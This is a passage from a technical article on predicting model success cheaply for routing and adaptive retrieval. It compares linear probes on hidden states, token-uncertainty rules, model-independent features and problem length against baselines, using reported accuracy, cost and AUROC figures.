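Milios and Pal show that a router doesn't need the candidates' own hidden states. They passed each question through one small model, Qwen3-4B, and fitted linear probes on its hidden states to predict how well five other candidates would do and how many tokens each would write. They compared their router with a random mix of the candidates, a baseline that Chen and colleagues left out. At equal accuracy, the router cost 15% to 47% less than the random mix on six of nine datasets and about the same on the other three.

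The router's advantage over the random mix also depended on accounting for how answer length varies between questions. When the router used the same success predictions but assumed that each model always writes an answer of its typical length, it no longer beat the random mix on MMLU-Pro or AIME. Reasoning models write far more for some questions than for others, so the chance of success alone isn't enough to decide which calls are worth their price.

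### When a cheaper signal is enough

For short factual answers, the uncertainty in the answer itself is a strong alternative to a score read from the hidden layers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 35 ways to decide when to retrieve. On TriviaQA, a rule based on the most uncertain token in the model's first answer retrieved for 22% of questions and reached 65.0% accuracy. The most accurate of the more elaborate systems reached 66.6%, but it called the model four times and the search engine twice per question. With 500 questions, that 1.6-point difference could easily be due to chance. On SQuAD and MuSiQue, the simple rules retrieved for almost every question, so they avoided almost no searches.

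Some signals don't require running the language model. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) describes 27 such features, including the type of question and how popular its subject is. Using them to decide when to retrieve led to answers about as good as those from uncertainty-based methods, with much less computation. These features don't reflect changes to the model, so a developer who changes it would have to collect new labels and fit the rule again.

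For maths, the wording of a problem can predict a model's success about as well as its hidden layers do. On GSM8K, predictive entropy, which grows with the length of the problem, performs much like Internal Confidence. Its AUROC is 66.4 for Qwen2.5-14B and 66.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 66.8 and 65.7 for Internal Confidence. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests, a problem's word count predicted the success of Qwen2.5-1.5B's greedy answers better than a linear probe did, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.68.

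Internal Confidence is most useful when answers are long, questions are varied, and there are too few labels to train a classifier. It still needs some labels to set the threshold, and those labels can also show whether a rule based on length or popularity would cost less.
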